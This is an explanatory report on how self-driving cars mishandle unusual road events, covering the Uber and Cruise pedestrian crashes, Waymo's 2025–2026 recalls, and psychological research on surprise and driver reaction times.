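The car could have avoided the woman by slowing down, without stopping completely. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations of her movement. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product, but the British test organisation Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy or hit it much more slowly. Uber had switched the system off because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies,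 and because the brakes could not prioritise commands from two sources.

That left the operator to stop the car, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up 1 second before. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the point where the road straightened, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber, which had cut the crew from two to one about five months before the crash and rarely checked the videos of its operators, even though people are known to be poor at watching for rare failures in automation.

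Uber then changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to reduce the force of an impact it could not avoid, and left Volvo's system switched on. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. That version recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact.

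That result shows that the sensor data were good enough, but not which of the changes made the difference, because the new version included all of them and others. The test also used the crash that Uber's engineers had studied most closely. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### San Francisco, October 2023

In the second crash, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at 9:29 p.m. The light turned green, both set off, and a woman began to cross ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane with oncoming traffic in front of her. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about six metres. She survived with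 severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by a law firm and one, partly redacted, by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The table follows his merged timeline, with times counted from the robotaxi's impact.

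| Seconds | On the street | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time; the car speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's lane |
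| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her | Loses her track; recognises her only intermittently from here |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | No braking yet |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi is almost upon her | Commands braking and steering for "occupied space" |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi stops and moves off again | Begins to pull over |
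| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | Has registered a fault in the car's motion |

Until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software correctly classified and tracked both, and predicted a path for each. It checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. According to Exponent, it did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian.

This is a failure at the fourth point, as when software labels two pedestrians correctly but misses that they are pushing a car. The gap is understandable because comparing road users with each other takes many more checks than comparing each of them with the car's own path. The public record doesn't show whether Cruise left out those checks to save computing or never thought of them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software had no way to represent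 such a collision or its results. That would explain why the robotaxi reacted so little to the Nissan's impact, which one of its own cameras recorded. The robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then sped up slightly.

The next loss came at the third point, when the software recognised the woman only on and off as she tumbled over the Nissan. It last recognised her 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked even though it couldn't identify her, because its software had registered that something occupied the space ahead and Cruise had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible pedestrian. Cruise's rule was the opposite of Uber's rule for "other", and Koopman counts it among the things that went right. But the command to brake came half a second after she had landed in the lane, and the robotaxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact.

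### How the robotaxi came to drag her

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, depending partly on where the car had been hit. To work that out, it looked up the other party's position just before the impact, but that record was wrong. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidars could register only one of her legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane. This was a partial loss at the first point, sensing. The software concluded that she had been at the robotaxi's side, registered a side impact, and chose to pull over.

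Unlike in Tempe, the label made no difference at this stage. Exponent notes that after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The software would have chosen the same manoeuvre even with a perfect classifier, because it had the position wrong.

Without a second error, the robotaxi might then have stayed where it stopped. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software therefore did not treat this as a valid place to stop, and the car moved off again after about a twentieth of a second. Staff at the company's remote assistance centre connected while it was moving.

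One of the side cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them, so this loss, too, occurred at the third point. Her body held the car back so much that a wheel began to spin. The software had not registered that anyone was underneath. It classed the difference in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and stopped the car, which could otherwise have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

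The lack of a camera underneath the car, which William Riggs pointed out, is only part of the explanation. Koopman argues that recognising the legs in the side camera's picture would have been enough, and suspects that the training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car.

He also thinks the robotaxi didn't need a special detector. Its software had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, then lost her, then registered a collision with something it classified as probably a person. In his view, that should have kept the robotaxi where it was until someone at the remote centre had looked. No single reading showed that she was under the car, but the sequence made it likely. The published findings don't describe any part of the software that combined these readings.

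### Was the San Francisco crash foreseeable?

In internal discussions that Koopman cites, Cruise's staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". One argued that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to speed up, hit the woman and send her over its roof into the next lane. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case".

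Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian in the robotaxi's first impact. At night, people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, and stopping from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore typically have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 passed between the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's. To avoid her completely, the robotaxi would have had to send the braking command the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent found that the collision "may not have been avoidable", but Cruise made a stronger claim in a public statement, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

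Koopman replies that pedestrians being hit and thrown into other lanes is "quite foreseeable". The two sides disagree partly because Cruise's staff were describing one exact sequence, while Koopman is describing a kind of event. Almost any crash looks absurdly unlikely when described in enough detail. A car doesn't need to predict where a body will land to slow down when someone is stranded in the next lane with a car heading for her. Exponent acknowledged that some drivers would have braked on seeing the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and it listed the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

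The robotaxi's speed supports Koopman's case. It accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. That prediction was correct, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the robotaxi had held the 13.5 mph it was doing when she left its lane, it would have been about six metres further back when she landed, roughly doubling the gap of 6.6 metres, and its braking distance would have been almost half as long. Even with the same half-second delay, it would have stopped short of her. This is a rough calculation made with hindsight, and it assumes that the robotaxi's actual speed rose steadily after she left its lane. But the software would only have needed to make some allowance for its prediction being incomplete, without foreseeing anything about the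 Nissan.

A human driver would probably also have hit the woman, but would almost certainly not have dragged her after the robotaxi had stopped. Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have known that there had been an impact of some sort and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Feeling the bump would be enough, even if the driver had not seen the woman land and did not know that she was under the car.

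Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard, treating the robotaxi as a machine that predicts better than a person when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, but requiring it only to match a reasonable driver when it fails to brake in time. His complaint about how to judge the crash is fair, but it doesn't affect the timings.

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Using its past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that the same fault might lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). Cruise had driven about five million miles by then, so its engineers could well have seen the crash as a freak event. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, and over that distance a fault with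 the same frequency would lead to between two and twenty such collisions.

Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have stayed where it first stopped. The recall changed only how the software chose between staying put and pulling over, not how it predicted a collision between two other road users.

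## Which unusual road events do robotaxis still mishandle, and why?

Cruise's recall after the San Francisco crash changed how its software made a single decision. Waymo, now the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, has been making similar repairs. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed at least five recalls over events that most drivers understand: school buses picking up children, flooded roads, freeway construction, closed freeway lanes, and officers directing traffic by hand.

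In a recall like this, the company must report the safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, and describe a remedy. The remedy for a software defect is usually an update, so the car rarely has to go back to a workshop. Waymo writes its own filings, so they reflect the company's view of its faults, but they are more exact about causes and dates than most press coverage.

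The table's third column assigns each loss to one or more of the five points, from sensing to choosing between rules. These assignments are an interpretation of the causes Waymo reported.

| Recall | What the cars did | Where the software lost the event | Remedy | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on too early | Understanding, then choice between rules | Changed priorities | 3,067 |
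| Floods, May 2026 | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Choice between rules | Avoiding roads at risk, until a final remedy is ready | 3,791 |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Classification or understanding in some cases, choice between rules in others | Better recognition, changed priorities, lower speed | 3,871 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes | Probably the same as in June | Staying off freeways, until a final remedy is ready | 4,488 |
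| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | Followed an officer, then lost sight of the officer | Sensing, then understanding | Software update | 4,488 |

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to software designed to keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and would then move it out of the way.

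The car had recognised the bus and begun to yield to it. But the software wrongly expected the bus to move, even though its stop arm was out, and so prioritised getting out of the way over staying put.

The considerate feature had been in the software for some time without causing this fault, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. On 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. This was the first case that Waymo traced to the fault. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses passed, and by 17 November every affected car had an update that gave top priority to waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

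A year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

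The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the fault had been active for only about two months before then and the cars went on meeting school buses for the rest of the school year. But if the fault had caused nearly all the incidents, few should have happened after the update removed it. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. According to the district's letter, quoted in the trade publication The Robot Report, one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it "was still in the road".

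One later case suggests why the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

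The December recall changed what the software did after it determined that a bus was loading. In January, the car was still trying to determine whether the bus was loading. Fixing how the software ranks its rules cannot help when the information that should trigger a rule is missing or wrong, so the car made the same visible mistake for a different reason.

Human drivers did no better at that bus. Six vehicles passed it while it was loading, five of them driven by people. Four of those five passed while the Waymo car waited, and the fifth followed the Waymo past the bus. The investigators don't say whether those drivers misunderstood the signals, failed to notice them or were in a hurry, but the case is a reason not to assume that people handle an event well because they understand it.

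### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the same defect, in which a car on a faster road might slow but not stop for a flooded lane it had detected.

The software had registered both the water and the danger, so the failure lay almost entirely in how it chose between rules. Waymo did not explain why the car went on. One plausible reason is that most water on roads is shallow enough to drive through, and stopping in a live lane on a fast road for every wide puddle would cause rear-end collisions. Slowing down is a sensible compromise when the risk is losing grip, but it doesn't keep a car from floating in deep water.

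Waymo's interim remedy in effect shrank the cars' operational design domain without changing that decision. On the day of the incident, the company used weather-related restrictions and map changes to stop sending cars to places where fast roads were likely to flood. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it reminded Waymo that the company still had to describe the final remedy.

Waymo could apply exclusion within hours, without first working out how to make a car judge the depth of water. But exclusion works only when somebody can predict the event, as with a forecast storm. A car that meets a burst water main on a dry afternoon will presumably still slow down and drive on.

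### Freeway construction and closed lanes

Freeway construction is the best test of these remedies, because Waymo has tried several of them and the problem came back.

The first group of incidents was in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Highway authorities had planned these closures in advance, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations accounted for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

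NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area entries to the software failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the first case, the planner never received information about the closure, while in the second it had the information but gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

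The second fault is easier to understand from the planner's side. Suppose a lorry starts to merge into the car's lane from the right, and the lane on the left is closed off by a row of cones. The closed lane is empty, so it is the safest place on the freeway if safety is measured only by distance from other objects. But a worker might step out from behind a truck parked 200 metres ahead, which a car at 60 mph would reach in seven and a half seconds. The cones mark that danger before any sensor can detect it, and a planner that treats them as small obstacles with a gap between them does not account for it. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told a reporter that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). His account is consistent with a conflict between hazards, though a passenger cannot know what the software was calculating.

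The June remedy addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down whenever the software detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the car slows even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

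By autumn, Waymo cars were entering closed freeway lanes again, and eight did so between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. The notice, numbered 26E086, covers all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

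The next day, highway patrol officers were running a "traffic break", a rolling roadblock in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. A Waymo car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

A traffic break has no cones or signs to show that the road is closed. A robotaxi could correctly label a police car as moving slowly and changing lanes, but a driver also has to work out what the officer is trying to do. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, the motoring journalist Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him because he had never heard of one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway. Guessing that an officer swerving in front of him with lights on did not want to be passed was enough,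 even without knowing a rule for the manoeuvre.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents had come after restrictions and corrective action that followed those of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The following week Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide. That is now the interim remedy for the closed-lane recall, so construction, like flooding, is now outside the operational design domain.

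The June remedy may have reduced the error rate, but the published totals are not enough to confirm it. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in April and May, and the November notice lists 11 in October and early November, but neither gives the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. After two updates intended to prevent the mistake, the three cars at Burlingame still made much the same one as the seven in May, at the same kind of closure. The fault was therefore not limited to unfamiliar variations such as the traffic break.

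### An officer out of sight

The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car obeyed the signal only while it could detect the person giving it.

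If so, the software had correctly interpreted the officer's gestures, which Mary Cummings thought very difficult in 2014. But it did not treat the instruction as still in force after the officer disappeared behind a bus. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes were similar in that the software lost the history of a pedestrian it had been tracking. In all three cases, the software gave too much weight to the latest sensor reading and too little to what came before it.

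Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. It has not said how the new software decides how long an instruction lasts, and no fixed duration is obviously right. A car that keeps obeying an old signal could stay at the junction after the officer has left. Hogan adds that the person waving may not be an officer, or may direct the car onto a freeway it is not allowed to use.

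### Why do the same events keep coming back?

There is a good argument for fixing how robotaxis handle unusual events one at a time. Waymo's school-bus update reached more than three thousand cars in twelve days, whereas a lesson that a human driver learns from a near miss helps only that driver. Hogan expects this kind of progress, "recall by recall". If each fix is permanent and the list of important events is reasonably short, the fleet should eventually become reliable.

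The recalls give reasons to doubt both conditions. The school-bus fault appeared when Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The considerate feature relied on those predictions, so it began to cause the fault even though nobody had changed the feature itself. Because parts of a driving system depend on each other in this way, any improvement can undo an earlier repair elsewhere. Testing every release against past incidents helps, but only with incidents already on record.

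Whether the second condition holds depends on how one counts events. A stop arm, a row of cones, a ramp sign, a weaving police car and a raised hand are five different things to detect, but to a human driver they are nearly the same event: somebody with authority has temporarily changed the rules here, probably to protect people who are not yet visible. Software that represented this shared meaning could apply what it had learned from cones to a police car. If it learns each signal separately, it needs more training for flares, or for a farmer standing in the road with his arms out. The public record doesn't show how far Waymo's software applies what it learns in one situation to others. The attempt to overtake the police came less than five months after an update that improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, which suggests that the software does this less than a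 person would.

Each kind of remedy also has a weakness. Changing the vehicle's priorities helps only if it first recognizes the event correctly, as the Austin bus case showed. Better recognition doesn't help if the vehicle still gives another hazard priority over the closure. Exclusion works only if somebody knows in advance where the event will be. Closures planned weeks ahead should therefore have been among the easiest cases, while a traffic break that an officer starts on the spot is among the hardest. Excluding freeways altogether avoids this problem, but it means giving up freeway service.

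### How can a fleet crash less than people and still fail at this?

Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in his account of the recalls. The figure can be true despite the recalls, because unusual events contribute only a small part of all crashes. The following numbers are invented and assume that people and a robotaxi fleet drive the same distance.

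| Situation | Serious crashes, people | Serious crashes, robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 98 | 2 |
| Unusual events | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 5 |

This fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes overall and 50% more in unusual events. Its advantage comes from the first row. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins attributes the company's record to fewer crashes of the kinds that "result from human impairment, distraction, or error", and software doesn't drink or look at a phone. But a fleet can have the steady attention that ordinary driving takes and still lack the ability to guess correctly what another person wants, which it needs to handle a traffic break.

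Misunderstanding an event also doesn't usually lead to a crash. A car that wrongly passes a school bus can still brake for a child, because the sensors and the software that avoids collisions keep working, as Waymo stressed in its December filing. Crash statistics are therefore a slow way to find these faults. None of the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn ended in a collision, but 11 entries are too few to rule out a serious danger to road workers. Even if each entry had a one-in-five chance of ending in a collision, independent of the others, there would be about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) of seeing none.

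Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is also difficult. The human average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a fleet that beats it by a wide margin will beat a sober, attentive driver by less. On the other hand, people often fail to report minor crashes, which makes the human record look better than it is. The comparison must also cover similar roads and conditions. Once robotaxis avoid roads that may flood, they have no flood crashes, while people who drive on those roads still do. Unless analysts remove those crashes from the human total, the fleet's relative record improves even though the cars handle water no better than before.

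Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles without anyone at the wheel for a precise comparison of death rates. The United States has a little over one road death per hundred million miles driven, so average driving would lead to only two or three deaths over the roughly 200 million miles these cars have covered. The statistical evidence for claims about less severe crashes is stronger.

Scale affects how the failures look from outside. When NHTSA began its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or 14 million miles, which makes one for every 1.2 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take a century to cover that distance. A human driver with one such ticket in a lifetime would have a decent record, but the fleet was getting one every four days or so. (Citations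 count only the passings that somebody caught, so the true rate was higher.)

A fleet's errors also come in clusters because the cars share software. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three at Burlingame. If one robotaxi mishandles a set of cones, those behind it will probably make the same mistake until someone at the company steps in. Human drivers have different habits and eyesight, so cones that confuse one may not confuse the next.

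An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. In the invented table, there are 95 fewer serious crashes, and most of the people spared are ordinary road users. The extra crash in the second row is more likely to involve a construction worker, a police officer or a child getting off a bus. California's regulator said it closed the freeways to Waymo's cars because there were workers in the lanes the cars kept entering. It did not dispute Waymo's overall record, but a low crash rate across the rest of the city does little to protect those workers.

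## How do people notice the unexpected, and when do they miss it?

A driver who comes up behind a police car weaving slowly across a freeway has to notice that this is unusual and then work out what it means. For half a century, psychologists have tested whether people notice unexpected events, and have found that people often miss them.

### Predicting what comes next

People follow an unfolding event largely by predicting it. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* gives the example of someone serving coffee to a guest. An onlooker combines what they see and hear with general knowledge of such situations to form an event model, a mental account of the current situation. The onlooker uses this model to predict that the guest will reach for the cup, and roughly how the guest's hand will move. Once the guest has the coffee, the model no longer helps with prediction, and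 the onlooker needs a new one.

Event segmentation theory, which the psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007, explains how people know when to change their model of what is going on. They constantly compare their predictions with what happens, and keep the same model while the errors are small. When the error jumps, they briefly pay more attention to their surroundings and revise the model. They experience this as the end of one event and the start of the next. In an example from *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events*, a hot dog over a fire warms up predictably for several minutes, then browns quickly, and nobody can tell exactly when it will burn.

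Suppose a driver is following a van with a mattress on its roof. The driver expects the van to keep its speed and the mattress to stay put. When a corner of the mattress lifts, that expectation fails, and the driver looks harder and switches to a model in which the mattress is about to come off. In the new model, the van may also stop and the cars alongside may swerve.

Psychologists disagree about how much noticing the unexpected depends on prediction error. In four experiments, *Prediction error is out of context* compared brief changes in a series of items with changes that lasted. A brief change should cause a prediction error, but people divided the series into separate events more strongly when the new task rule and reward stayed in place for another five or six items. They divided it just as strongly when a counter told them how many items remained before the change, which should have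 removed most of the error. These experiments concern how people organise their memories, so they bear less on what a driver notices in the first second. Growing uncertainty may also lead people to look for a new explanation before any prediction has failed, as when a driver no longer knows what a van will do.

### Sudden changes

People's attention can also shift to things they didn't predict. A bang, a flash or a sudden movement at the edge of vision makes people turn towards it before they have decided to look. Ivan Pavlov, who studied this orienting reflex in dogs, called it the "What is it?" reflex. It weakens when the same thing keeps happening without consequence, which is why drivers soon stop noticing the tick of their indicators. The reflex is useful for unexpected events because it doesn't depend on recognising anything. A driver will glance at a sheet of metal sliding off a lorry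 before knowing what it is.

But the reflex responds to the change itself, so people can miss a large change when something hides the moment it happens. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes several experiments on this "change blindness". When a photograph and an altered copy alternate with a blank screen between them, people struggle to find the difference. In another experiment, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions, and a different person took the stranger's place while two people carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian. Many pedestrians kept giving directions without noticing.

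A passing lorry can hide a change on the road in the same way. Some important events involve no sudden change. If a child walks behind a parked van and doesn't come out the other side, no flash or movement attracts the driver's attention, so only a driver who expected the child to reappear will notice.

### Measuring surprise

The neuroscientists Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed a way to measure surprise as the size of the change in an observer's beliefs. As *Novelty or Surprise?* sets it out, the observer starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and gives each one a probability, called its prior. When new data arrive, the observer updates each probability with Bayes' theorem:

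P(M|D) = P(D|M) × P(M) / P(D)

Here M is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(M) is the prior, P(D|M) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable the data were overall. The result, P(M|D), is the updated probability, or posterior. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posteriors from the priors:

surprise = sum over every M of P(M|D) × log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

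The logarithm counts how many times each probability has doubled or halved, and the sum weights each count by the updated probability. The answer is in bits.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian on the kerb will cross. The pedestrian turns towards the road and leans forward, and the driver's estimate rises to 70%. The probability of crossing has grown by a factor of 70, or about 6.13 doublings, while the probability of staying has fallen from 99% to 30%, or about 1.72 halvings. Weighting these changes by the new probabilities gives a surprise of 0.7 × 6.13 − 0.3 × 1.72, or about 3.8 bits. If the driver's estimate had started at 50%, a rise to 70% would have been a surprise of only about 0.12 bits.

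A simpler measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, so it is high for anything improbable. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes an example of Itti and Baldi's that separates the two measures. A viewer is very surprised when a television suddenly shows static. Every later frame of static is a pattern of dots the viewer has almost certainly never seen, so its surprisal stays high. But once the viewer has concluded that the signal is lost, further frames change no beliefs, and the Bayesian surprise falls to almost nothing. Heavy snowfall in front of a windscreen works in a similar way.

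People's eye movements fit the Bayesian measure of surprise fairly well. According to *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Itti and Baldi found that improbable parts of a scene attract people's gaze, but less strongly than the parts that most change their beliefs. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which Bayesian surprise also predicted where people divide one event from the next, and did so better than surprisal.

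*Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2022) found that monkeys paid most attention to moderately surprising events, and less to very predictable or very surprising ones. They did so without any reward, and earlier research had found the same preference in people, including infants. One explanation is that learners get little from events too strange for them to process, so the preference may help with learning even though it would be a poor design for a hazard detector.

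### Hypotheses that are not on the list

Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by a number that depends on the evidence. The pedestrian's movement raises the driver's estimate that she will cross from 1% to 70% only if that movement is 231 times as likely when she is about to cross as when she is not. If the driver had started at one in a million, the same movement would have raised the estimate to only about 0.02%. If the driver had started at zero, no evidence could have raised the estimate, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

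Bayesian surprise therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer has, and it can be zero even in an emergency. Suppose a program considers only two hypotheses about a pedestrian, that she will cross (1%) and that she will wait (99%). Then another car hits her and throws her sideways. If that movement has a one-in-a-million chance under either hypothesis, the probabilities stay at 1% and 99%, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

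Surprisal would be about 20 bits, enough to show that something was wrong but not what, and every flurry of snow would also produce a high value. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had a similar gap, as its software did not account for a collision between the pedestrian and the car beside the robotaxi.

A person who begins with the same two hypotheses can still understand what has happened by adding a third. Someone who has never imagined a pedestrian being thrown into the next lane can work out that it happened from knowing what happens when a heavy object hits a light one. Bayes' theorem doesn't describe this step, because it only redistributes belief among the hypotheses an observer already has.

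### Surprise and drivers' reaction times

Traffic engineers have traditionally treated a driver's reaction time as roughly constant for a given kind of signal. In 2000, Marc Green proposed about 0.7 seconds for expected signals, 1.25 for unexpected ones such as brake lights, and 1.5 for something that suddenly enters the road. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), by Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo, argues that such figures don't work on real roads, a limitation Green has since pointed out too. Waymo wants to know how quickly an attentive driver would respond so that it can compare its cars with that standard.

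Reaction times depend heavily on the situation. In published experiments in which the car ahead braked, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the gap between the cars explained 88% of the variation between studies. It can also be hard to decide when to start timing. For example, a car on a side road may approach at a steady speed and fail to give way. The driver on the main road can see it all along, but it becomes alarming only when it is too close to stop comfortably.

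Engström and colleagues measure a driver's response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. In their account, further evidence then accumulates until the driver's belief that there is a conflict passes a threshold, and the driver brakes or swerves. As with a detector's confidence threshold, a low threshold makes responses fast but causes some needless ones, and a high threshold makes responses late.

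To test this, they used recordings from a large American study in which more than 3,000 people drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They examined 60 rear-end crashes and near crashes and kept 36. In each one, annotators marked the first surprising sign, such as brake lights coming on where there was no visible reason to slow. They also marked the moment when it became unmistakable that the gap was closing, which they defined by how fast the image of the car ahead was growing. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time, and the best-fitting line was

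reaction time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The formula gives a driver response time of 0.63 seconds if a hazard is obvious at once and 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become obvious. In the second case, a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers about 19 metres more before the driver responds.

They then applied the formula to four earlier simulator studies, where average reaction times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. Its predictions ranged from 0.94 to 2.36 seconds and explained 62% of the variation. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but it is based on four averages, and the formula underestimated the longest by 0.8 seconds. Among the 36 individual events, ramp-up time explained only about 30% of the variation. Human annotators still had to do the hardest part of the calculation, which was judging what each driver would have expected.

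*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) automated that judgement with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network predicts where each road user is likely to be in the next few seconds, and the method compares earlier and newer predictions for the same moment. One of the paper's measures counts only outcomes that had seemed unlikely and have become more likely. A car that cuts in without warning therefore causes much more surprise than one that changes lanes with its indicator on.

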